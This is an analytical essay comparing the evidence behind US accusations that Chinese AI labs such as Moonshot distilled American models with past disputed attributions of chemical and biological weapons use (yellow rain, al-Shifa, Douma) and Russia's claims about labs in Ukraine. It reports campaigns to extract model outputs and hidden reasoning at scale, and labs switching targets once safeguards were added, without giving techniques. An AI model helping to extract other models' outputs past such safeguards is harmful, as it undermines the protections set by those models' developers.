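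That spring, the US State Department sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise distillation with foreign governments, according to TechRadar. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that Washington's plan to counter distillation would worry China's AI laboratories.

### The July accusation against Moonshot

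Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, on 15 July. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that the company had covertly distilled American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Jacob Helberg, by then a senior State Department official, called the alleged distillation "a heist". He had told Reuters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs in K3.

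Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several AI researchers called the accusations "political" or "reckless". They also pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. That argument concerns whether distillation is theft and doesn't settle whether Moonshot used distillation.

Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, argued that because Fable became available to the public on 1 July, Moonshot would have had to train a leading model in 15 days, which he sarcastically called a world record. Two weeks is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, so Fable cannot be the source of most of what K3 can do. But a developer can use distillation late in training to refine a model that already works. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Xian's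 point is therefore a strong argument against the claim that Fable explains K3's performance, but a much weaker one against the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers.

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This could be true even if the company also distilled American models, because a model can improve for several reasons.

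Kratsios claimed more than the public evidence could support. He may have seen unpublished company records or intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell whether his claims also went beyond the evidence he had.

### The September advisory and Beijing's reply

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a formal advisory about distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the activity dated back to at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far, and quoted the agencies' view that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

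The agencies alleged that the companies sent requests by several routes and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They also accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique. Developers usually train their largest models on trillions of tokens, so billions would be a small share. The volume alone does not support the "critical core" claim, but it does not refute it either, since a fairly small number of good answers can matter a great deal late in training.

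The agencies also said in the advisory that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A government that knows what a company is doing has not necessarily ordered it, and the agencies said only that awareness was likely. A minister who turned this into "China is stealing our models" would drop that qualification and accuse a state instead of six companies.

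Beijing called the accusations groundless. According to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*, the Commerce Ministry said that the United States was using distillation as a pretext "to achieve industrial monopoly" and accused it of double standards. In July the ministry had itself accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026) repeat this accusation in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, without naming any of the companies. They also complain that the American agencies provided no evidence.

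The ministry's spokesperson also defended distillation as a common practice among developers worldwide. This defence differs from calling the accusations groundless, because if distillation is normal and harmless, the agencies could be right about what the companies did but wrong to condemn it.

The charge of a commercial motive has some basis. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied Washington against cheaper Chinese models, and The Standard reports that Chinese models account for about 60 per cent of American companies' use of OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said in July that leading American laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition" and that the "Kimi Panic" had to stop. Sacks disagreed in public, which the Energy Department did not do over Iraq's aluminium tubes. But he was objecting to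 new restrictions, and the companies' commercial interest does not make their allegations false.

### What later evidence adds about distillation

In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. This is about 12 times its February figure, although better detection and a longer period may explain some of the increase.

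OpenAI reported on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* says that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and traced a core group to people linked to Moonshot. OpenAI sees requests to its own models, so its report is separate evidence that people at Moonshot tried to distil American models. The advisory may be weaker evidence, because Anthropic had already given technical details to the authorities and the agencies could partly have been repeating what the companies told them. OpenAI's report provides little evidence about K3, because the campaign it describes began in July, the month Moonshot released the model.

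In October *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that newer models from Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on answers from GPT-6 Astra. Its sources were anonymous, and IBTimes UK notes that no public technical records confirm the claim. Two models can also give similar answers even if neither learned from the other, for example if both learned from the same websites.

The best support came in late November from people familiar with the Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, quotes one of them as saying that new safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed Moonshot's work, and that Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. Another said that similar safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model. The safeguards could hardly have slowed these companies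 unless the companies had been relying on answers from the protected models. These sources are also anonymous, and someone explaining a late product has a reason to blame outsiders, but they are not American competitors or Washington officials.

This makes it fairly likely that Moonshot distilled American models on a large scale. It has not been proven that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's outputs, or that the Chinese government knew about the distillation. No published test separates what distillation added to K3 from what Moonshot's own engineers achieved.

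### Moonshot's chips

The White House said in July that Moonshot had used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips remotely, through a facility in Thailand. A person familiar with the company's purchasing told Bloomberg that Moonshot had access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. The source did not make clear whether Moonshot was renting the chips legally or buying them without permission. Bloomberg also reported that Moonshot used about 20,000 Nvidia chips belonging to Alibaba, one of its investors. Alibaba denied supplying the chip model Bloomberg named, but did not deny providing 20,000 Nvidia chips.

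On 10 November Bloomberg reported on documents indicating that some of Nvidia's best chips were in China. Lianhe Zaobao's *文件显示月之暗面在中国租用英伟达顶级AI晶片* summarises the documents in Chinese. Moonshot had supposedly agreed to rent in August 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 processors, worth 432 million yuan (about $65 million). The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, signed two loan agreements with a Beijing bank on 4 August, and the bank filed details in an official credit database two days later. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone held an American export licence for the servers.

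After Bloomberg asked the companies for comment on 3 November, the database records no longer mentioned Moonshot. A Moonshot spokesperson said the company currently had no commercial relationship with Lingmeixin, had never taken part in or authorised the loans, and knew nothing about them.

The change to the records looks suspicious, but it has more than one possible explanation. Someone may have removed Moonshot's name to hide a real contract. Or Lingmeixin may have named a famous customer to help it borrow money, and someone corrected the record once a journalist asked. The word "currently" in the denial also means that it does not rule out a relationship that had already ended. The signed contract, delivery records or the servers' usage logs could settle the matter.

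Even if the documents are accurate, they do not confirm the July allegation, which concerned chips in Thailand. The servers would also have been a small addition to the 20,000 chips that Moonshot reportedly used through Alibaba, even though the B300 is much faster than those chips. Servers of this type usually hold eight processors each, which would make 256 in total.

### The sanctions threat and the November rule

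Almost immediately after the July accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was already investigating whether companies such as Moonshot had gained illegal access to American chips. Paul Triolo warned that Chinese retaliation could wreck both the planned AI dialogue and the September summit, according to The Standard. The dialogue and the summit both survived. The late-November Reuters report lists the chip rule and the safeguards among Moonshot's difficulties but doesn't mention sanctions.

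The new chip rule took effect on 19 November. Until then, American controls had mainly covered the shipment of chips. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so:

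12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres already providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Moonshot had discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, according to a CNBC report relayed by UA.News in *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*. A cluster of that size would be far above the limit.

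The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from getting around existing controls by using data centres in third countries. It names no Chinese company and does not mention distillation, though Thailand's inclusion on the list could suggest that the rule is a punishment for what Kratsios alleged. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a broader aim from the rule, to stop "certain foreign actors" using American computing technology to threaten national security.

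Concern about rented chips also predates the accusation. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, before Anthropic's first disclosure, though the Senate did not pass it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the rule to the growth of data centres in Southeast Asia that served Chinese customers from the early 2020s onwards. A scandal at Nvidia in November had added to worries about Chinese access to its chips. BIS says that the National Security Council and the Treasury, which Bessent heads, wrote the rule. The July allegation may have helped those who wanted the rule, but this evidence does not show that the allegation caused it.

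The rule does affect how to judge the allegation about Thailand. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its export rules. If that was still the law in July, Moonshot could have used restricted chips in Thailand without anyone breaking the rules. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited such arrangements since 2023, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier data-centre arrangements "contestable". So people could agree on where the chips were and who used them but still disagree about whether anyone broke the rules. A vaguely worded capability trigger would cause the same kind of disagreement.

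The rule could affect a company in roughly the same way as a conditional halt, but without any finding against the company. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to twelve or more, and delay its next flagship model until about mid-2027. Chinese developers whom nobody has accused of distillation face the same restrictions.

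### Claims about capability

No American official in these disputes claimed that a Chinese model had crossed a defined threshold of danger. The agencies came closest in September, when, according to Chen and Li, they wrote that distillation was helping Chinese models narrow the technology gap and thereby improving China's military and cyberattack capabilities. That day Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Both statements could be true, since a developer that copies may stay close behind without ever leading. But neither is about what a particular model can do, so no test could disprove them.

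Government testers could examine more specific claims. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models that American companies submit voluntarily, and it has also tested Chinese ones. Like BIS, it is part of the Commerce Department. Beijing could therefore dismiss an alarming result as the work of its accuser, at least until another country repeated the test, as it could with an open-weight model such as K3.

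The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks. Like the American companies' estimates, this can help a third country judge how likely an accusation is to be true before it examines the evidence. If an American model first passed the electricity network test in January, a typical Chinese model would pass between May and August. An accusation in March would need strong evidence about the particular model, while one in October would be plausible from the start. The estimate is much less useful for judging claims about an unreleased military model.

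Testers also need the best American models to measure how far Chinese models lag behind them. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to give the British institute its latest model before release, and that some British officials feared American companies were going along with Washington's protectionism. If the institute had to compare new Chinese models with older American ones, the gap would look smaller than it was, and a premature accusation against a Chinese developer would be more believable.

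## Disputed findings on chemical and biological weapons

Nobody outside Moonshot can examine how the company trained K3. Investigators of an alleged chemical attack usually have more evidence, because they can send soil, blood or weapon fragments to a laboratory. Even so, laboratory results have supported accusations that were almost certainly false, and governments have dismissed careful findings as fabrications.

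### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Southeast Asia (Tucker 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*). According to Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, Haig said the United States had "physical evidence" and described the poisons as not native to the region. The alleged victims were Hmong villagers in Laos, whom the CIA had once armed against the communists, and soldiers and villagers in Cambodia. Two State Department reports listed about 400 attacks. Witnesses often described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and handed in leaves, bark and stones with yellow spots a few millimetres across.

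The fullest review of the evidence is *The Yellow Rain Affair* (2008), by two of the accusation's main critics, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and the British chemical weapons specialist Julian Perry Robinson. It drew partly on telegrams and reports that the American government had since declassified.

Almost all the results behind the accusation came from one contractor laboratory, at the University of Minnesota. It reported tiny amounts of trichothecenes, toxins that certain moulds produce, in the yellow material and in blood and urine from alleged victims. The laboratory had published more than 20 papers on trichothecenes in the previous four years and had handled much larger quantities of them, so traces left on glassware or equipment could have contaminated the samples.

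Other laboratories could not confirm the results. In one yellow sample, Minnesota reported 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2, the highest level in any sample from an alleged attack. The US Army's chemical laboratory and Britain's Porton Down tested portions of the same sample and found none, although their tests should have detected a few parts per million. The Army laboratory later tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. Porton Down tested about 70 samples and a Swedish defence institute about 50, with the same result.

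American military intelligence replied that the toxins had decayed before these laboratories tested for them. But pure T-2 is stable, and Meselson and Robinson knew of no experiment in which it broke down under the laboratories' storage conditions. It does disappear quickly from a living body. When Army researchers injected monkeys with T-2, its main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours. Most refugees had walked for weeks through Laos before anyone took their blood.

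Haig's report to Congress claimed that the toxins appeared only in samples from alleged attacks and never in controls, which are samples from people whom nobody had attacked. An internal military intelligence report of April 1987 listed 24 positive results among 146 controls. At that rate, the laboratory would have reported about 13 positives in 80 samples from people who had never been near an attack:

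80 × 24/146 ≈ 13

The laboratory had actually reported about 30 positives in some 80 samples from alleged victims. The difference does not support the accusation, because the alleged victims had given their samples far too late for the toxins to remain. Meselson and Robinson add that military intelligence may never have told the laboratory that some of the samples it found positive were controls.

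Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, gives a different reason to doubt the link with an attack. It reports that toxin levels were not significantly higher in the yellow samples than on other plants in Southeast Asia. If that is correct, the toxins could have come from natural mould, which, like laboratory contamination, would not be evidence of a weapon.

The yellow material also had an innocent explanation. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added commercially collected pollen to help the poison stay in people's lungs. An intelligence analyst called this a "very clever, clever mixture". But Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. She also found that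 no two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf, which would be very odd for a weapon made in a Soviet factory.

Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, concluded from a description of the spots that they were bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched bees leave their nests together and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees flew too high to see easily, so people below could have blamed an aircraft. Villagers in Jiangsu, China, had feared the same thing in 1976, until university scientists examined the droppings.

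According to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*, a State Department official dismissed the bee theory as "pure speculation" and pointed to evidence from other sources. Much of that evidence came from interviews with refugees. In 1979 an Army team used a questionnaire that included "Where were you when it happened?" The team's interpreters had selected only people who said they had seen or suffered chemical attacks, so someone who doubted that an attack had happened had little chance of being interviewed.

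A joint team from the State and Defense Departments investigated more thoroughly between 1983 and 1986. It reinterviewed witnesses and looked for other people who had been in the same place. One man who had claimed to see attacks "with his own eyes" now said he had only heard about them. A former resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, but had seen no sign of them. In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government never made this public, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it only through freedom of information requests.

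Nobody recovered a confirmed chemical munition, even though more than half of the interviews summarised in Haig's report mentioned rockets. Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used chemical or biological weapons in Laos or Cambodia, apart from riot-control agents. They took part in the dispute, but some of their strongest evidence comes from American government laboratories and investigators. Refugees did die, but disease, smoke and explosives could account for the symptoms that witnesses described. Some Hmong people still reject the bee explanation.

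The accusation probably began as a sincere mistake and became an exaggeration when officials kept defending it after their own laboratories and field team had failed to confirm it. The US government eventually stopped pressing the accusation but, as of 2008, had never withdrawn it.

### The soil sample from al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, about two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. The strike killed one employee and wounded eleven, according to the encyclopedia entry *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*.

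American officials said that soil from near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reported that an agent had supposedly collected the soil two months before the strike and that a laboratory had analysed it a month later. An official quoted in The Independent claimed "high confidence" that the factory produced a precursor unique to VX. He also said the government had seen no commercial products from the site, which was in fact the largest pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum and made medicines for people and animals.

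Even a perfect chemical test could not have shown that the EMPTA in the soil came from the factory, rather than from a shipment passing through or a contaminated container. The CIA's agent had taken the sample across the road from the factory, which further weakened the link. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the sample could show only that EMPTA had been present months before the attack, whereas a lawful military target must serve a military purpose at the time of the attack.

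Washington also claimed that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) contradicted this, according to a *New York Times* report cited by the World Socialist Web Site (1998). The State Department's intelligence bureau also strongly doubted the evidence, as it later doubted the claims about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the United States could not have demanded a challenge inspection there. Sudan asked for a UN investigation after the strike. Human Rights Watch criticised the United States for rejecting that request, keeping its evidence secret and refusing to let an independent laboratory analyse the soil.

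Thomas Tullius, a chemist working for the factory's owner, later took samples at 13 places in the ruins. Several laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product in any of them, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), which strongly opposed the strike. The owner had an interest in this result, and the missiles had wrecked much of the site, but one sample came from a good place to look, an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole factory.

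An article in The New York Review of Books defended the American claim by citing a former al-Qaeda member's court testimony, which it called partial corroboration that the group had been involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. The testimony supports a suspicion about the group's activities in the city, but it isn't evidence that they took place at the al-Shifa factory. American officials later acknowledged that their case for bombing the factory was weaker than they had first suggested.

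### Three bodies investigating Syria

The OPCW began investigating alleged chemical attacks in Syria's civil war in 2014. Its members disagreed about whether investigators should only establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon (fact-finding) or also identify who had used it (attribution). Blood and soil samples alone may be enough for fact-finding, but attribution also requires evidence about weapons, aircraft and chains of command.

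| Body | When it began | What it had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | 2014 | Whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon |
| OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2015, ended 2017 | Who was responsible in cases the first body had confirmed |
| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team | Work began in 2019 | Who was responsible in confirmed cases that the Joint Mechanism had not decided |

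On 4 April 2017 a nerve agent killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria. Three days later, before the Fact-Finding Mission had reported, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it said the attack had come from.

The mission could not safely visit the town. Its staff attended autopsies and took blood and urine from survivors in a neighbouring country, but they had to accept soil and other material that others had collected. They could not confirm first-hand what had happened to those samples before they received them. However, the Syrian government also supplied samples from the town, and these contained sarin too. In June the mission concluded that people had been exposed to sarin or a similar substance.

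The Joint Mechanism then compared chemical markers in the sarin with those in the stockpile that Syria had surrendered, and concluded that the sarin's makers had most likely used an ingredient from that stockpile. It judged that an aerial bomb had probably caused the crater, and found that Syrian aircraft had been close to the town at the time. In October it declared itself "confident" that the Syrian government was responsible.

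The investigators also published evidence that did not fit the rest. Hospital records listed 57 patients as arriving before the attack. The investigators could not tell whether someone had staged these cases or hospital staff had written down the wrong times in the confusion. Because they disclosed the problem, critics could judge whether it outweighed the other evidence.

Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the findings and vetoed several attempts to extend the Joint Mechanism's mandate, which ran out that November. When another attack killed dozens of people five months later, no international body had the authority to decide who was responsible.

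### Douma: the attack and the first finding

In April 2018 Syrian forces were trying to capture Douma, the last rebel-held town in a besieged area near Damascus. On the evening of 7 April, reports of a chemical attack spread. Rescuers found many dead in one apartment building, which had a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. A second cylinder lay on a bed in another building. The rebels agreed to surrender the next morning.

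Syria and Russia claimed that rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack. Russian officers visited one of the buildings on 9 April, and the Russian military announced that it had found no sign of chemical weapons. The United States, Britain and France blamed Syria and bombed two military sites there on 14 April. The OPCW's inspectors first reached the buildings on 21 and 25 April, guarded by Russian military police.

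The inspectors collected 64 samples of concrete, wood, fabric and other materials. Their laboratories looked for substances that chlorine leaves behind when it reacts with other chemicals, because they had little chance of finding the gas itself, which disappears within hours.

In March 2019 the OPCW mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. It considered the cylinders a "possible" source of the gas. Sight Magazine's *Syria denies OPCW's findings on chemical weapon attack in 2018* explains that the mission did not identify who was responsible because it had no mandate to assign blame.

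### The leaked dissent

Two months later, a critical website published an engineering assessment by an OPCW employee the organisation calls Inspector A. He thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. If he was right, it was much more plausible that rebels had staged the attack.

Another dissenter, known publicly as "Alex", claimed that the OPCW had suppressed doubts within the investigation. WikiLeaks published several internal emails and documents in November and December 2019. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) reports that his supporters had treated his claims as established for weeks before any of these documents appeared. It interprets the documents as showing normal arguments within an investigation. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, similarly said that he encouraged "serious and professional" debate among his staff.

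According to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020), one former inspector later told a UN meeting that there were "serious misgivings" within the team by July 2018 about whether a chemical attack had occurred. He also said he respected the OPCW and wanted science and engineering to resolve the disagreement.

According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), the director-general had already ordered an inquiry in July 2019 into how the information became public. Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, told member states that she had led it with help from two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 witnesses, but Inspector A and a second former employee, Inspector B, declined to take part. The OPCW called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated".

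The investigators also challenged how much the men knew about the case. They concluded that Inspector A had written a personal document without full information. Inspector B belonged to the mission but never left its command post in Damascus, because he had not completed the training he needed to visit Douma. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reports that most of the team's work took place after he had left the OPCW.

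These are good reasons not to treat either man as speaking for the whole mission, but they do not refute Inspector A's engineering argument, because someone with incomplete information can still notice a real mistake. The inquiry dealt with confidentiality, and the OPCW did not publish a detailed answer to that argument until 2023. The OPCW might have avoided some of the suspicion by including both the assessment and a reply in its original report. The American intelligence agencies had at least printed the dissents over Iraq's tubes in their classified estimate.

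### Who dropped the cylinders on Douma?

In June 2018 the OPCW's members gave its staff the power to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, despite opposition from Syria and Russia. The Investigation and Identification Team began this work the following year. It could not punish anyone or make a final ruling that Syria had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention.

In its report on Douma, the OPCW (2023) found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian Air Force helicopter had dropped two cylinders, and that gas from the first had killed 43 people. Its investigators reviewed more than 19,000 files, statements from 66 witnesses and data from 70 samples.

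The chemical tests provided strong evidence of chlorine gas, rather than household bleach that somebody had spread afterwards. Bleach can produce trichlorophenol, which has three chlorine atoms, but the team's chemist considered tetrachlorophenol, which has four, evidence of very concentrated chlorine gas. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol close to both cylinders. It also occurs as an impurity in some wood pesticides, but the laboratories did not find the main ingredient of those pesticides. They also found no highly chlorinated compounds in a control sample from 20 metres along the street.

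The team checked the chain of custody, which is a record of who held each sample from collection to testing. The record was weaker for one important piece of concrete from the first building. A third party had collected it on 8 April, and the team had to reconstruct what had happened to it before it reached a laboratory in July. But the finding did not depend on the third party's honesty, because the OPCW's own inspectors had collected a pillow cover and paint containing tetrachlorophenol from the second building, as well as wood from both buildings that showed other signs of chlorine.

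Staging this evidence would also have required unusual knowledge. Conifer wood from a water-tank support and a bed contained two chlorine compounds together. The chemist said that no study published by April 2018 had reported this combination as a sign of chlorine gas. Someone staging an attack could hardly have planned for a test that scientists did not yet know about, or known which pieces of wood inspectors would choose.

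Inspector A's strongest argument concerned the first cylinder, which had made a hole in the roof without going through. He assumed that an aircraft would have dropped it from at least 500 metres and calculated that it should then have broken through completely, so he concluded that someone had probably placed it in an existing hole. The team's experts replied that he had given no reason for the 500-metre minimum, and that his results could just as well mean the cylinder had fallen from a lower height.

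A simple formula shows how much this assumption matters. If air resistance is ignored, an object's vertical speed after falling a height *h* is:

*v* = √(2*gh*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A cylinder dropped from 500 metres would hit the roof at about 99 metres per second, and one dropped from 175 metres at about 59. According to calculations in an earlier expert report for the Fact-Finding Mission, a speed of roughly 55 metres per second would match the damage if the cylinder had hit the roof directly. The later team's trajectory expert simulated almost 80,000 possible falls with air resistance and found that a drop from about 175 metres would produce that speed.

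Inspector A also thought that the second cylinder could not have passed through the hole above the bedroom with its valve intact. The cylinder and its metal frame were originally about 167.5 centimetres long, and the hole measured 166. But the impact had bent the fins and torn the frame, shortening them to about 150 centimetres. The team's explanation of how the cylinder had bounced onto the bed was less complete, since its expert could show only that this was physically possible. Placing both cylinders by hand would have meant carrying objects that weighed nearly 300 kilograms up several flights of stairs during heavy shelling.

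The evidence of who carried out the attack was less direct than the evidence that chlorine was used. Records from flight observers showed five helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:23 and circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. Witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Only Syria and Russia controlled the airspace, but both flew helicopters of this type and had forces at Dumayr. The team blamed Syria partly because it had information that the Syrian Air Force had assigned helicopters to the unit leading the offensive. It also had earlier findings that Syria had dropped similar cylinders on two other towns, and it had no conclusive evidence that anyone else had flown the helicopters over Douma.

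This met the team's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The team removed some names from its report and protected its witnesses, so readers cannot check every step. The team also could not examine the sites or the cylinders. Syria had refused access, and in 2021 it told the OPCW that the cylinders had been destroyed.

Syria's government continued to deny responsibility after the report. Robinson's *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack* called the report another attempt to hide the truth. But the team had answered the main engineering objection with calculations that other experts could criticise, and neither Syria nor Russia had given it evidence to support the claim that the attack was staged. Arias said it was now up to other countries to act, according to The New Arab's *OPCW says Syrian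 regime to blame for deadly 2018 Douma chlorine attack* (2023). OPCW members had already suspended Syria's voting rights after an earlier attribution report.

### Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that the United States was supporting biological weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States did support laboratories there, through a Defense Department programme to reduce biological threats. Ukrainian scientists ran them to detect and respond to dangerous diseases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need Biological Verification and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation*. Russia presented this ordinary public health work as evidence of a weapons programme.

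The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate like the OPCW. Article V lets members consult one another about a problem, and Article VI lets them complain to the UN Security Council. Russia used both. The members met under Article V in August and September 2022 but could not agree on a conclusion. The Federation argues that this gave Russia an opportunity to continue its campaign by presenting the question as unresolved.

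Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate. On 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal failed because it needed nine votes in favour. The Council had only declined to investigate Russia's claims, though the Federation describes this as a rejection of them. No UN team visited the laboratories, and the United States, which Russia had accused, was one of the three members that voted against the proposal.

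Russia repeated the accusation at a conference of the convention's members later that month. Its delegation showed a film that included pesticide-spraying drones in a car park, and said the drones had been modified to carry biological weapons. The film also showed cardboard boxes with American aid stickers and a list of disease samples that staff had supposedly destroyed before filming. None of this would let an independent laboratory test the claim. The delegation repeatedly complained that the United States had not answered its questions, even though the answers were on a public UN website.

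The Federation, an American organisation that campaigns for stronger checks on biological weapons, considers the accusation deliberate disinformation. Outsiders cannot know what every Russian official believed, but Russia's public evidence fell far short of its claims. The Federation also notes that the United States abandoned negotiations on a verification system in 2001. A permanent inspectorate might have been able to clear the accused laboratories in 2022.

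### Evidence that an AI dispute would lack

The Douma investigation was more convincing than the American cases partly because outsiders could see how the pieces of evidence supported each other.

| | Yellow rain | Al-Shifa | Douma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collected the samples | Mostly refugees and soldiers | A CIA agent | Mostly OPCW inspectors |
| Who tested them | One laboratory reported most of the toxins, and government laboratories could not confirm them | A laboratory working for the United States | Three OPCW-approved laboratories and a forensic institute |
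| What the investigators published | Selected results, but not their own team's doubts | Very little | Detailed methods, without some names and sources |
| Who assigned blame | The United States | The United States | A team with a mandate from OPCW members |

Several of these strengths could carry over to an AI treaty. For example, more than one laboratory could test Heron, and inspectors could publish their methods alongside any dissent. Testers could also work without knowing which of several models was under suspicion, so that they wouldn't try harder to get a high score from the accused state's model. The 24 controls that tested positive in the yellow rain tests show why someone must then publish the other models' results too. A treaty could also authorize a single body to decide both whether a model had crossed the trigger and who controlled it.

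A chemical attack leaves physical traces at the site that have no equivalent for an AI capability. Chlorine disappeared from Douma within hours, but it left marks in wood, concrete and paint that inspectors could still find two weeks later. If Heron passes the network test on Monday and its developers delete it on Tuesday, its capability leaves no mark on the building or the chips. Records of the test may survive, but Country B can alter or delete those too.

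Inspectors who receive a copy of Heron could keep an unbroken chain of custody from then on. This would show that nobody had swapped the model between the handover and the test, but not that Country B had handed over the right model. The accused state could choose the only sample, whereas inspectors at Douma chose which pieces of wood and concrete to take, and nobody could have prepared every surface in advance.

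## Two suspected nuclear sites, one visited and one not

Inspectors can choose their own samples only if they can reach the site. In 1999 American officials walked through a tunnel complex in North Korea that US intelligence agencies suspected contained a secret nuclear plant. No foreign inspector has gone to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, to check an American claim that China secretly set off a nuclear explosion in 2020.

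### Kumchang-ri

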